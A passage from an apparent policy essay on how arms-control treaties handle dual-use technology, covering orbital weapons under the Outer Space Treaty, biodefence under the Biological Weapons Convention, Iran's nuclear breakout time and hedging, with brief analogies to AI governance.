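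Reading "peaceful" as "non-military" fits the word's more natural meaning and has a precedent in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for "peaceful purposes only" and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". If "peaceful" meant only "non-aggressive", the promise to use the Moon "exclusively" for peaceful purposes would add nothing, because the UN Charter already forbids aggression everywhere.

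Another argument against reading "peaceful" as "non-military" is that it would make Article IV's separate bans on bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon redundant. A stronger argument is that "exclusively for peaceful purposes" applies to the Moon and other celestial bodies, whereas the paragraph on orbit bans only weapons of mass destruction. The treaty's general references to peaceful use are in the preamble, which can guide how rules are interpreted but does not create rules.

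State practice has largely settled that military satellites are allowed in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union were both flying them when they signed the treaty, and both continued. Japan's parliament took "peaceful" to mean "non-military" from 1969, but a 2008 law allowed the country to use space for defence. Whether peaceful use of the Moon can include military activity remains open in principle, though the treaty expressly bans most of what a military would want to do there.

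### Weapons in orbit in late 2026

As far as outsiders know, no state has broken the treaty's core ban by putting a nuclear weapon in orbit in the 59 years since it took effect, even though there has been no means of inspecting satellites. The ban also required little restraint, since the United States had studied orbital bombardment before 1967 and decided that it did not need it.

The most serious threat to the ban is a suspected Russian weapon. In early 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed satellite to destroy other satellites. That April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed Article IV, while denying any plan to break it. Suspicion centres on a satellite that Russia launched in 2022 into an unusual, high-radiation orbit. Most accounts identify it as Cosmos-2553, though Stein calls it Cosmos-2558. He thinks Russia may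 have used it to test how electronics survive there, and that it has since failed.

If the flight carried no warhead, it was legal because, as Keeny said in 1967, Article IV does not forbid testing a system that could carry one. A deployed weapon would plainly break the letter of the treaty, but other states might not be able to prove it because they cannot inspect the satellite.

The United States plans to put conventional weapons in orbit. Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, includes satellites that would shoot down missiles soon after launch. The ABM Treaty banned space-based missile defences until the United States left it in 2002, and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not cover interceptors without nuclear warheads.

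No interceptors are in orbit yet. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed important ground tests in August (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). The system could need thousands of interceptors because satellites keep moving and few are near a launch site at any moment (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). If an interceptor can reach a rising missile only within 600 kilometres, it covers about one 450th of the Earth's surface. A country that spread its interceptors evenly would then need about 450 in orbit to have one in range, and 4,500 to fire once at each of ten missiles launched together.

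Cost may end the Golden Dome programme before any treaty does. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, puts the expected cost at $1 trillion.

China seems to have been the first to fire such a weapon. In October 2026 it launched a missile from Earth and tried to hit it with a projectile from a satellite, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit. On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed the test and called it the first use of a weapon from space, although US Space Command had accused Russia of firing a projectile from a satellite in July 2020.

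Public tracking data neither confirm nor rule out the Chinese test. In *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (2026), Novelly reports that the tracking company LeoLabs said it had seen minor signs of odd behaviour by the satellite, Shiyan-33, on 2 September and 27 October, but not enough to link them to a weapons test. Paparo said China had used the launch from the ground to hide the one from orbit. In *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (2026), Altman notes that it is therefore uncertain whether the ground-launched missile was a target at all. The projectile fired from orbit could also be useful against satellites, so the old difficulty of telling missile defence from anti-satellite weapons now extends to weapons fired from orbit.

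None of the reports suggests that the Chinese weapon was nuclear, so the test appears to have complied with the letter of Article IV. But conventional weapons in orbit make the nuclear weapons it forbids more attractive. Shooting down thousands of interceptors one at a time would be slow and expensive, whereas a single nuclear explosion could disable many satellites. Stein expects Golden Dome to push Russia further towards putting a nuclear weapon in orbit, even though using it would destroy Russian satellites too.

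## Biological weapons and research permitted as defence

Germs are even harder to regulate than dual-use satellites, because nobody can test a vaccine without some of the germ it should protect against. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, therefore allows states to hold dangerous germs only for peaceful purposes.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 parties on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

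### A ban that depends on purpose

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced by NTI, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep two things. The first is biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The second is weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed" to use such agents or toxins in war or for other hostile purposes.

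The first part is a general-purpose criterion. The treaty has no inspectors, but an inspector applying this criterion would check what a laboratory holds and how much, then ask whether any peaceful purpose needs that type in that quantity. A few vials of anthrax in a vaccine laboratory would pass, but tonnes would not, because no vaccine research uses that much. The second part requires no such comparison, because its drafters saw no peaceful use for a germ bomb.

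This wording closes the kind of loophole that allowed the gas cylinders at Ypres and the light carrier *Ryūjō*. No state can design a germ that falls just outside Article I, because the article covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Genetic engineering barely existed in 1972, but the convention covered engineered organisms from the start.

The drawback is that the dispute moves from the object to the reason for having it. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, had proposed "the intent" of a national programme as the test for telling offensive work from defensive. In a paper hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, he concedes that the test is circular. Outsiders who want to know whether a programme is offensive must find out its intent, and their main evidence of the intent is the programme itself. The American government's definition has the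 same problem. The State Department (2025) defines a biological warfare programme as a "leadership-approved effort intended to" acquire or keep agents for possible use as weapons, so a foreign laboratory's status depends on a decision that its government took in private.

Leitenberg's paper also quotes a 1992 volume from the New York Academy of Sciences on a second difficulty, which is that Article I bans development but does not mention research, offensive or defensive. A scientist who studies how a germ could become more dangerous may be doing research, which the article does not cover, or the first stage of development, which it bans. The text does not define where research ends and development begins, and a research exemption in an AI rule could leave the same question open.

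### Three American projects

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (New York Times, 4 September 2001), Miller, Engelberg and Broad revealed that American agencies had for several years secretly copied the main steps that a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. The projects began under President Clinton, and the Bush administration planned to expand them.

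In Project Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had contractors build and test a model of a Soviet germ bomb that it feared other countries might buy. Officials argued that the United States needed to know how well such a bomb would work in order to defend against it, and that the model lacked a fuse and other parts of a real weapon. Critics replied that Article I allows protective work with germs but makes no such allowance for bombs.

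The critics' reading is simpler, but the second part of the article covers only devices "designed" for hostile purposes, and a government lawyer can argue that the agency designed its model for a test chamber. But this argument has no obvious limit, because any state could call its first few bombs study models.

Bacchus was a Pentagon project to find out whether a small team could buy ordinary commercial equipment, set up a germ production plant and escape notice. The team built the plant in Nevada and grew bacteria in it. This is hard to fault under Article I, since the bacteria were harmless and the plant was there to test American intelligence. The stronger complaint was about secrecy. Since 1987 the parties have exchanged annual data on their biological activities, and since 1991 they have also asked each other to describe their biodefence programmes. Other parties would want to learn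 about a plant that mimics a weapons factory from the state that built it, before hearing of it elsewhere.

Jefferson, a Defense Intelligence Agency project, was still a plan when the story broke. The agency wanted to make a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported creating, to test whether the vaccine given to American soldiers worked against it. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said the agency was studying whether this was feasible and that the United States had complied with the convention "in all instances", according to International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001).

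Two days after the report, Rosenberg and Leitenberg (2001) argued in *Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?* that no defensive measure can protect a civilian population from biological weapons. If so, defence is a weak justification for creating new strains. But their argument does not undermine the case for Jefferson, which concerned soldiers, whom the government could vaccinate in advance. Using a small quantity to test an existing vaccine is close to the standard example of a preventive purpose.

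The White House acknowledged the programme the same day and called it purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). But some Clinton officials had worried that the work broke the treaty, and officials told the Times that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done all three things at once. The same was probably true of the Pentagon's missile defence tests in the 1980s.

There is no evidence that the United States wanted germ weapons, so none of this makes the projects evasion. If the critics are right about Clear Vision, it broke the letter of the treaty to serve the treaty's purpose, which is closer to the opposite of evasion.

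Other governments mostly kept quiet, according to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001), even though the news came only weeks after the United States had rejected a plan to enforce the convention. An Associated Press headline listed by the Acronym Institute (2001), "US anthrax plan worries Russians", suggests there was some concern in Russia.

### How one state's defence becomes another's threat

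The attacks of 11 September came a week after the Times report, and letters containing anthrax then killed five people in the United States. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on biological weapons, put American spending on civilian biodefence at $414 million in the 2001 financial year and a proposed $7.6 billion for 2005, about 18 times as much. Much of that money went to hospitals and vaccine stockpiles, which are clearly not weapons work. In *Arms Control Today* in 2004, Tucker worried about a smaller and newer part of the budget that paid for studying threats by recreating them.

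He describes a spiral. Suppose state A suspects that state B has a new germ. A makes some of it to test its vaccines, and keeps the work secret to avoid revealing which vaccines fail. B learns that a closed laboratory in A is making a dangerous agent. B cannot see the purpose, so it takes precautions of its own, which A then discovers. Both states can truthfully say that they have complied with Article I, though they are now closer to being able to make a weapon.

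Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist, explained in *International Security* in 2003 why biology is especially prone to this. Weapons programmes, defensive programmes and ordinary biotechnology need largely the same skills and equipment. States also hide their defences, because an attacker who knows which vaccines an army has can choose a different germ. A government can reassure its neighbours by letting them see its tanks or missiles, but it weakens its biological defences if it reveals them.

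Secrecy around defensive programmes also helps states that are violating the treaty. If offensive programmes were the only secret ones, a closed military laboratory would be strong evidence of a violation. It is much weaker evidence when states with defensive programmes close their laboratories too.

Defensive work can be dangerous even when no rival reacts to it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this.

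It is less clear that the spiral has produced any weapons. In an article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), Glenn Cross and Seth Carus call fears of a near-term biological arms race overstated. They argue that states have historically struggled to find good military uses for germs, and that being associated with them is politically damaging. They see a few "persistent problem actors" but no general rush to arm. Their view fits the record since 2001 fairly well. No government is publicly known to have started an offensive programme in response to the American projects, though one that had would hide it.

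The clearer effect has been on accusations. In 2022 Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour, three members voted against and ten abstained. The charge returned in June 2026, from the American government. *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), announced evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries.

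A week later a Russian general cited the release as proof that Ukraine had breached the convention. He pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied the germs that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from the biodefence programme that Koblentz directs at George Mason University, accused the intelligence director of promoting Russian disinformation.

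The map does not show a breach, because it lists only types of germ, and a breach of Article I also depends on quantity and justification. A public health laboratory has good reason to study anthrax in a country where animals catch it. One of the examples in the release concerned the danger that Russia might attack or seize a laboratory. The justification test makes the charge weak but also hard to refute, since Ukraine cannot disprove a hidden purpose by publishing a list of what it holds.

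### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, was expanding the largest biological weapons programme in history at about the time it ratified the treaty. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and did make some. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people.

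In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed its existence in April 1992.

The Soviet programme violated the treaty in secret. Officials denied that the anthrax existed rather than arguing that tonnes of it had a protective justification. When the American projects were exposed, the White House admitted them within a day and defended them as lawful, whereas the Soviet government kept to its story about tainted meat for as long as it could.

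The choice fits the earlier comparison of payoffs. A general-purpose criterion leaves very little of a forbidden capability lawfully available, so evasion is worth little to a state that wants germ weapons. With the invented numbers used there, secret violation was worth 7.4 when the chance of detection was 0.2. If the share of the capability that a loophole offers falls from 0.7 to 0.2, evasion is worth only 1. A tightly worded rule without inspection therefore does little to stop a determined government, which will cheat where it might otherwise have looked for a loophole. The permitted purposes still helped the Soviet Union, because they gave it an explanation for why a civilian organisation owned such large plants.

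### The protocol that failed

The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask it for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where five states hold a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* recounts that in 1991 the parties set up an expert group, VEREX, to look for possible verification measures. Formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995.

By the spring of 2001 the chairman had a complete draft protocol. States would declare their most relevant sites, including biodefence facilities. A new organisation would send inspectors to some of these at random, and it could investigate suspected breaches at a party's request. In July the United States rejected the draft and any further work on it. The American delegation said that the protocol would not catch cheats but would expose biodefence work and the trade secrets of drug companies. Officials later told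 the Times that the need to keep projects like Bacchus secret had been a significant reason for the rejection. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference adjourned for a year, and the group has not met since.

A hypothetical example shows why the American argument about detection had some force. Suppose states declare 1,000 sites, five of which hide offensive work. Inspectors find something suspicious at 80 percent of the guilty sites and, because innocent laboratories have the same equipment, at 5 percent of the others. They would flag four guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones, so only one accusation in 13 or 14 would be right. A second visit to the flagged sites, with the same error rates, would leave three guilty sites and two or three innocent ones under suspicion. In practice it would help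 less, because whatever made an innocent site look suspicious the first time would probably still be there.

Iraq's case offers evidence for both sides. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, and Iraq still hid its offensive programme until 1995. But the inspectors exposed the programme partly through ordinary accounting, when Iraq could not explain what had happened to tonnes of imported supplies for growing bacteria. Evidence is harder to remove from records of purchases, staff and production than from a laboratory.

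The protocol would also have slowed the spiral even if inspectors never caught a cheat. Declarations would have told other governments about American biodefence work from the start, and regular visits would have made it easier to believe that the work was defensive. Openness also carried a risk, because a published account of which vaccines fail is useful to an attacker. The draft tried to protect secrets by letting states limit what visitors saw, but the more a state could hide, the less a visit would reassure others.

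### Findings and talks in 2026

There is no international inspectorate, so national governments, especially the United States, judge compliance. In its April 2025 report, the State Department covers four countries it suspects of noncompliance.

| Country | American finding | Evidence given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | Renovation of a former Soviet military virus centre; declarations with "nothing new to declare" |
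| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and violates Articles I and II | Production capacity; no declarations since 1990 |
| Iran | Raises concerns | Toxin research at institutions linked to the military; few and incomplete declarations |
| China | Raises concerns, and may not have eliminated its old programme | Military research on marine toxins that it does not declare |

The State Department says that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme. The public evidence is not enough to establish this, though the department notes that more information may be available at a higher classification level. Renovated buildings and missing declarations are consistent with either a weapons programme or a secretive defensive one.

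Iran's case comes close to hedging. The report says that Iran keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate research into the production of lethal agents if its leaders ask, but that nobody knows whether they have. It also says that some of Iran's permitted work is hard to distinguish from work the convention would prohibit. A country with a good pharmaceutical industry has much of that flexibility whether or not its leaders want it.

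Talks on verification have resumed in a weaker form. A working group on strengthening the convention must report to the 2027 review conference on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had five negotiating days left after its August session. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed sharply about export controls. When the group met again in Geneva on 7 December, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told it that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). More than 110 states, a record, took part in the annual data exchange in 2024, but nobody checks what they submit.

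The United States now says it wants verification, and in September 2025 President Trump called at the United Nations for an AI system to verify compliance with the convention. DiNanno told the Senate in March 2026 that his department was working to make it a reality "in the very near term", but did not explain how it would work (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, 2026). Software could plausibly compare trade records, scientific papers and satellite images across thousands of laboratories, much as the inspectors in Iraq compared purchases with production. It would still have to infer a laboratory's purpose from equipment that innocent laboratories also own.

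Any verification system also needs the consent of the states it would monitor. The convention's review conferences decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block one in 2027, as the United States did in 2001.

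## Nuclear programmes that stop short of a bomb

The Biological Weapons Convention covers germs as well as germ bombs, but the ban in the main nuclear treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), applies much closer to the finished weapon. The NPT entered into force in 1970 and recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article II, as published in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, forbids every other party to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those parties to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy.

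Enrichment and reprocessing can both produce material for either power reactors or bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to 3 to 5 percent for most power stations or about 90 percent for a bomb. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Civil use needs more enrichment capacity than military use. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, the enrichment work needed to fuel Iran's Bushehr power reactor for one year could produce enough uranium for about 25 bombs.

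The treaty does not define "manufacture". In 1968 William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, told the Senate that enriching uranium or stockpiling material for a peaceful programme would not break Article II as long as inspectors could monitor it. A state can therefore come very close to building a bomb without breaking the letter of the treaty. Article X also lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

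### How to work out breakout time

Analysts usually define breakout time narrowly, as the time a country would need to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb. The usual benchmark is about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Breakout time depends mainly on how much enriched uranium the country already has, how enriched it is, and how quickly its centrifuges can enrich more. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so that the heavier isotope, uranium-238, drifts outwards.

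Engineers measure the work of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU), using a method that *Another Dirac* (2010) traces to the physicist Paul Dirac. If F kilograms of feed yield P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work in SWU is P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). Making one kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU. Making enough for a bomb takes about 5,200 SWU.

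Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, used a similar figure, 5,000 SWU, in his 2015 Washington Institute paper *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Iran was running about 9,000 basic IR-1 centrifuges, each able to do up to one SWU a year, so it would have needed between six and seven months. Starting from its large stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent would have cut that to three months.

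Partly enriched uranium saves so much time because most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and can remove uranium-238 without losing any uranium-235.

| Enrichment | Atoms of uranium-235 | Atoms of uranium-238 still to be mixed with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 7 | 993 |
| 3.67% | 7 | 184 |
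| 20% | 7 | 28 |
| 60% | 7 | 5 |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |

Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, an enrichment plant removes 988 unwanted atoms to reach 60 percent uranium-235 and only about four more to reach 90 percent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the waste, but most of the work still comes before 60 percent. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) assumes a smaller bomb that needs 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. It estimates that enriching this much takes about 4,000 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium and 96 from Iran's 60 percent stock.

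Iran's breakout time has changed greatly since 2013. The first two columns below come from the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). The last column combines Lincy and Milhollin's estimate with figures from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

| | Before the interim deal of 2013 | Under the 2015 agreement | June 2025 |
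|---|---|---|---|
| Most enriched stock | About 200 kg of gas at 20% | At most 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 440.9 kg of uranium at up to 60% |
| Centrifuges | More than 10,000 IR-1s running | 5,060 IR-1s enriching | Over 20,000 installed, many much faster than the IR-1 |
| Breakout time | 2–3 months | About 12 months | About a week for five bombs |

These are minimum times, which assume the centrifuges run without trouble. They also leave out the work of turning the gas into metal, building the explosive device and fitting it to a missile. Former American officials have said this work would take Iran about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the total at two years. But a country could do it in small laboratories that are hard to find, whereas enrichment plants are large and inspectors know where the declared ones are.

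Breakout time matters mainly relative to how fast others can respond. Heinonen thought inspectors would notice an open breach within about two weeks, but would need at least three months to confirm a concealed one from environmental samples. A year's breakout time would then leave at most nine months for diplomacy, sanctions or force. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A country that needs only a week to make enough material for a bomb could do so between two checks.

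### Japan's plutonium and Iran's uranium

Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official, wrote the standard definition of nuclear hedging in the journal *International Security* in 2003. A hedging state keeps, or seems to keep, a realistic option of building nuclear weapons with its own technology within weeks to a few years. Levite's leading example was Japan.

Japan reprocesses spent fuel and at the end of 2024 owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of it was in Britain and France, but the 8.6 tonnes in Japan would be enough for more than 1,000 bombs at the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kilograms each. Plutonium from power reactors is awkward to build weapons with, but the IAEA applies the same benchmark to it. Japan's plutonium therefore puts it at least as close to a bomb as Iran's uranium put Iran in 2013. A 1969 foreign ministry paper, made public in 1994, recommended that Japan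 keep the technical and economic potential to make nuclear weapons.

Few governments treat Japan as a proliferation threat. Inspectors can account for its plutonium, and the IAEA has regularly concluded that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The United States also promises to defend Japan, which weakens its motive for a bomb. By contrast, Iran built its enrichment plant at Fordow in secret, and the IAEA found that Iran had run a coordinated weapons programme until 2003. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent is also hard to explain, since the fuel at its Bushehr reactor is enriched to only 4.5 percent.

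I think this difference in treatment is mostly reasonable, because the evidence about the two countries' purposes is so different. But Japan holds much more plutonium than its reactors currently use, and China has complained about the stock. If Japan's alliance or intentions changed, other countries would have less reason to feel reassured, and Japan would still have the plutonium.

### Does being close to a bomb help?

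Political scientists call the capacity to build nuclear weapons "nuclear latency". A country can have it simply because it has a large civil nuclear industry, whereas hedging is a policy.

Statistical studies disagree about what latency does for a state. In 2015 Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of the enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries had built since 1939. Their preliminary tests suggested that countries with such plants were less likely to be targets in military disputes. In their 2017 article *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found that latency brought few of the benefits that states expect from nuclear weapons.

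Part of the difficulty is that countries do not acquire these plants at random. The Netherlands enriches uranium and nobody threatens to attack it, but its NATO membership explains that better than its centrifuges do. The category is also broad. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes latency as a spectrum from uranium mines and a small research reactor to large enrichment plants, expertise in explosives and suitable missiles. A measure that records only whether a country has a plant puts the Netherlands and Iran in the same group.

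In articles and a 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, Tristan Volpe explains why the results might conflict. A state that uses its nuclear programme to extract concessions has to both threaten to build the bomb if it gets nothing and promise to stop if it gets what it wants. Others will not believe the threat if the state has too little capability, or the promise if it has too much, so its bargaining power is greatest somewhere in the middle.

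Iran's history fits this fairly well. It negotiated relief from sanctions in return for limits when its breakout time was two to three months, and Israel and the United States bombed it when its breakout time was days. But the sanctions relief was a modest gain, because many of the lifted sanctions were punishments for the nuclear programme itself. The bombing had other causes too, including a change of American president and the damage Israel had done to Iran's air defences and allies in 2024. One country's experience cannot show where the middle is, and a government takes a large risk if it relies on finding it.

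### A limit on readiness itself

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five nuclear-armed members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Unlike the NPT, it limited how ready Iran could be to make a bomb. The Obama administration wanted a breakout time of at least a year, and the negotiators turned that aim into quantities that inspectors could count.

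Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched gas for 15 years, and for ten years it could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. To keep Iran from using plutonium for a bomb, the rules required it to redesign an unfinished reactor at Arak to make less than a kilogram of weapons-usable plutonium a year, send that plutonium abroad, and forgo reprocessing for 15 years. Other clauses banned work on uranium metal and restricted activities that could help design an explosive device. Inspectors monitored the production of centrifuge parts as well as the enrichment plants.

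The limits worked together to prevent substitution. If the agreement had capped only the number of centrifuges, Iran could have replaced its IR-1s with IR-6s, which by Iran's account do about ten times as much enrichment work. If it had limited centrifuges but not enriched uranium, Iran could have shortened its breakout time by building up a stockpile. The SALT negotiators had left a similar gap when they froze launchers but not warheads. The limits also constrained Iran's civil programme, since 5,060 IR-1s could do only about 4 percent of the enrichment work needed to fuel the Bushehr reactor.

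The limits held for more than three years. The IAEA verified Iran's implementation from January 2016, and in January 2019 the American director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, still estimated the breakout time at about a year. This is good evidence that an agreement can limit hedging directly, at least when a few physical quantities determine breakout time and inspectors can measure them.

Critics made two strong objections, that the limits would expire and that Iran could go on developing better centrifuges in the meantime. Heinonen warned before the agreement that machines ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1 would greatly shorten breakout times. Levite (2021), in *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?*, doubted that the agreement's terms could still keep Iran from approaching the nuclear threshold.

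A rough model in Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short* estimates how long Iran would need to produce enough fully enriched uranium for a bomb. Under the 2015 limits, it would need about seven months to accumulate enough 3.67 percent uranium and almost two more to enrich it fully. Rearranging the centrifuges would bring the total closer to a year. With the centrifuges and pace of installation that Iran had reached by 2025, the same limits would give only four to five months. Even if Iran started with no centrifuges installed and no enriched uranium, it would need only about six or seven months, provided that it had enough machines in storage or could make them quickly. No agreement can erase what Iranian engineers have learned, and better centrifuges weaken a fixed limit in the way that greater algorithmic efficiency would weaken a compute cap.

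### How the limits ended

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal failed because the United States left it, not because Iran found a loophole. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step. It passed the 3.67 percent limit on uranium enrichment in July 2019 and began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. In February 2021 it stopped implementing its commitments altogether, and that April it reached 60 percent enrichment.

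Iran took these steps openly and told the IAEA in advance, and the Arms Control Association judged in 2020 that Iran was trying to win back sanctions relief. Lincy and Milhollin list the steps as violations, but Iran argued that the agreement allowed it to respond when another party stopped meeting its obligations. Whether or not they were violations, each step gave Iran more bargaining power and a shorter breakout time.

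On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the inspection arrangement required by Article III of the NPT, because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The board did not find that Iran had built a bomb. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In September Britain, France and Germany brought back older UN resolutions, using a clause in the resolution that had endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement. The IAEA treats the older resolutions as requiring Iran to suspend enrichment, but Iran rejects their return as invalid.

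The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Large-scale fighting has mostly stopped, but Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, has said that Iran "will not remove a single atom" of its enriched material (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported on 21 November that talks had stalled over the stockpile.

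Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with any confidence. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency did not know the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or how many centrifuges it had. Satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by mid-November inspectors still did not know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the first attack. Iran has not let them return to any of the nuclear sites bombed in June 2025. It says that it will resume full inspections when conditions permit, but cannot discuss them while the United States threatens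 to bomb its nuclear sites.

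## Which limits have held, and why

Treaty cruisers, MIRVed missiles and the Soviet germ plants are well known because the limits that should have stopped them did not. A history made of such cases can show how governments get round a limit, but not how often they do it or which kinds of limit fail. Suppose states evaded ten of 40 arms limits, and six of those ten were narrowly worded. If 18 of the 30 limits that held were also narrowly worded, the share is 60 percent in both groups, so narrow wording would not explain the evasions, though it might seem to in a history of the ten alone.

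Selection also happens before a treaty exists. Governments tend to sign limits they expect to keep, as Downs and colleagues argued, and the limits they could not agree on rarely appear in a list of treaties. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, partly corrects for this with a dataset that includes every arms control agreement proposed since 1945, signed or not. The effect of a treaty's design is also hard to isolate. A treaty may succeed because its drafters did well or because the problem was easy, and the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that the problem also shapes the design governments choose.

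### Which weapons governments have managed to limit

In a 2023 article, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe studied every technology that states have turned into a distinct weapon or weapon carrier in the modern era. They found 24, from firearms to cyber weapons, and counted five of them twice because they had changed enough over time, which makes 29 cases.

Vaynman and Volpe's first variable is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military use from its civil use. They judge this by physical features, by whether weapons and civil goods share a development path, by how governments deploy them, and by how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Their second variable, integration, is how widely and cheaply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A government that opens a drone factory to inspectors, for example, also shows a rival how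 it makes its other drones. A treaty therefore needs more inspection when military and civil uses are hard to tell apart, but governments accept less inspection when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: satellites before 1970 and long-range rockets after 1970. Governments agreed limits on both | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Governments agreed many limits, usually checked by their own intelligence or by restricted inspections |
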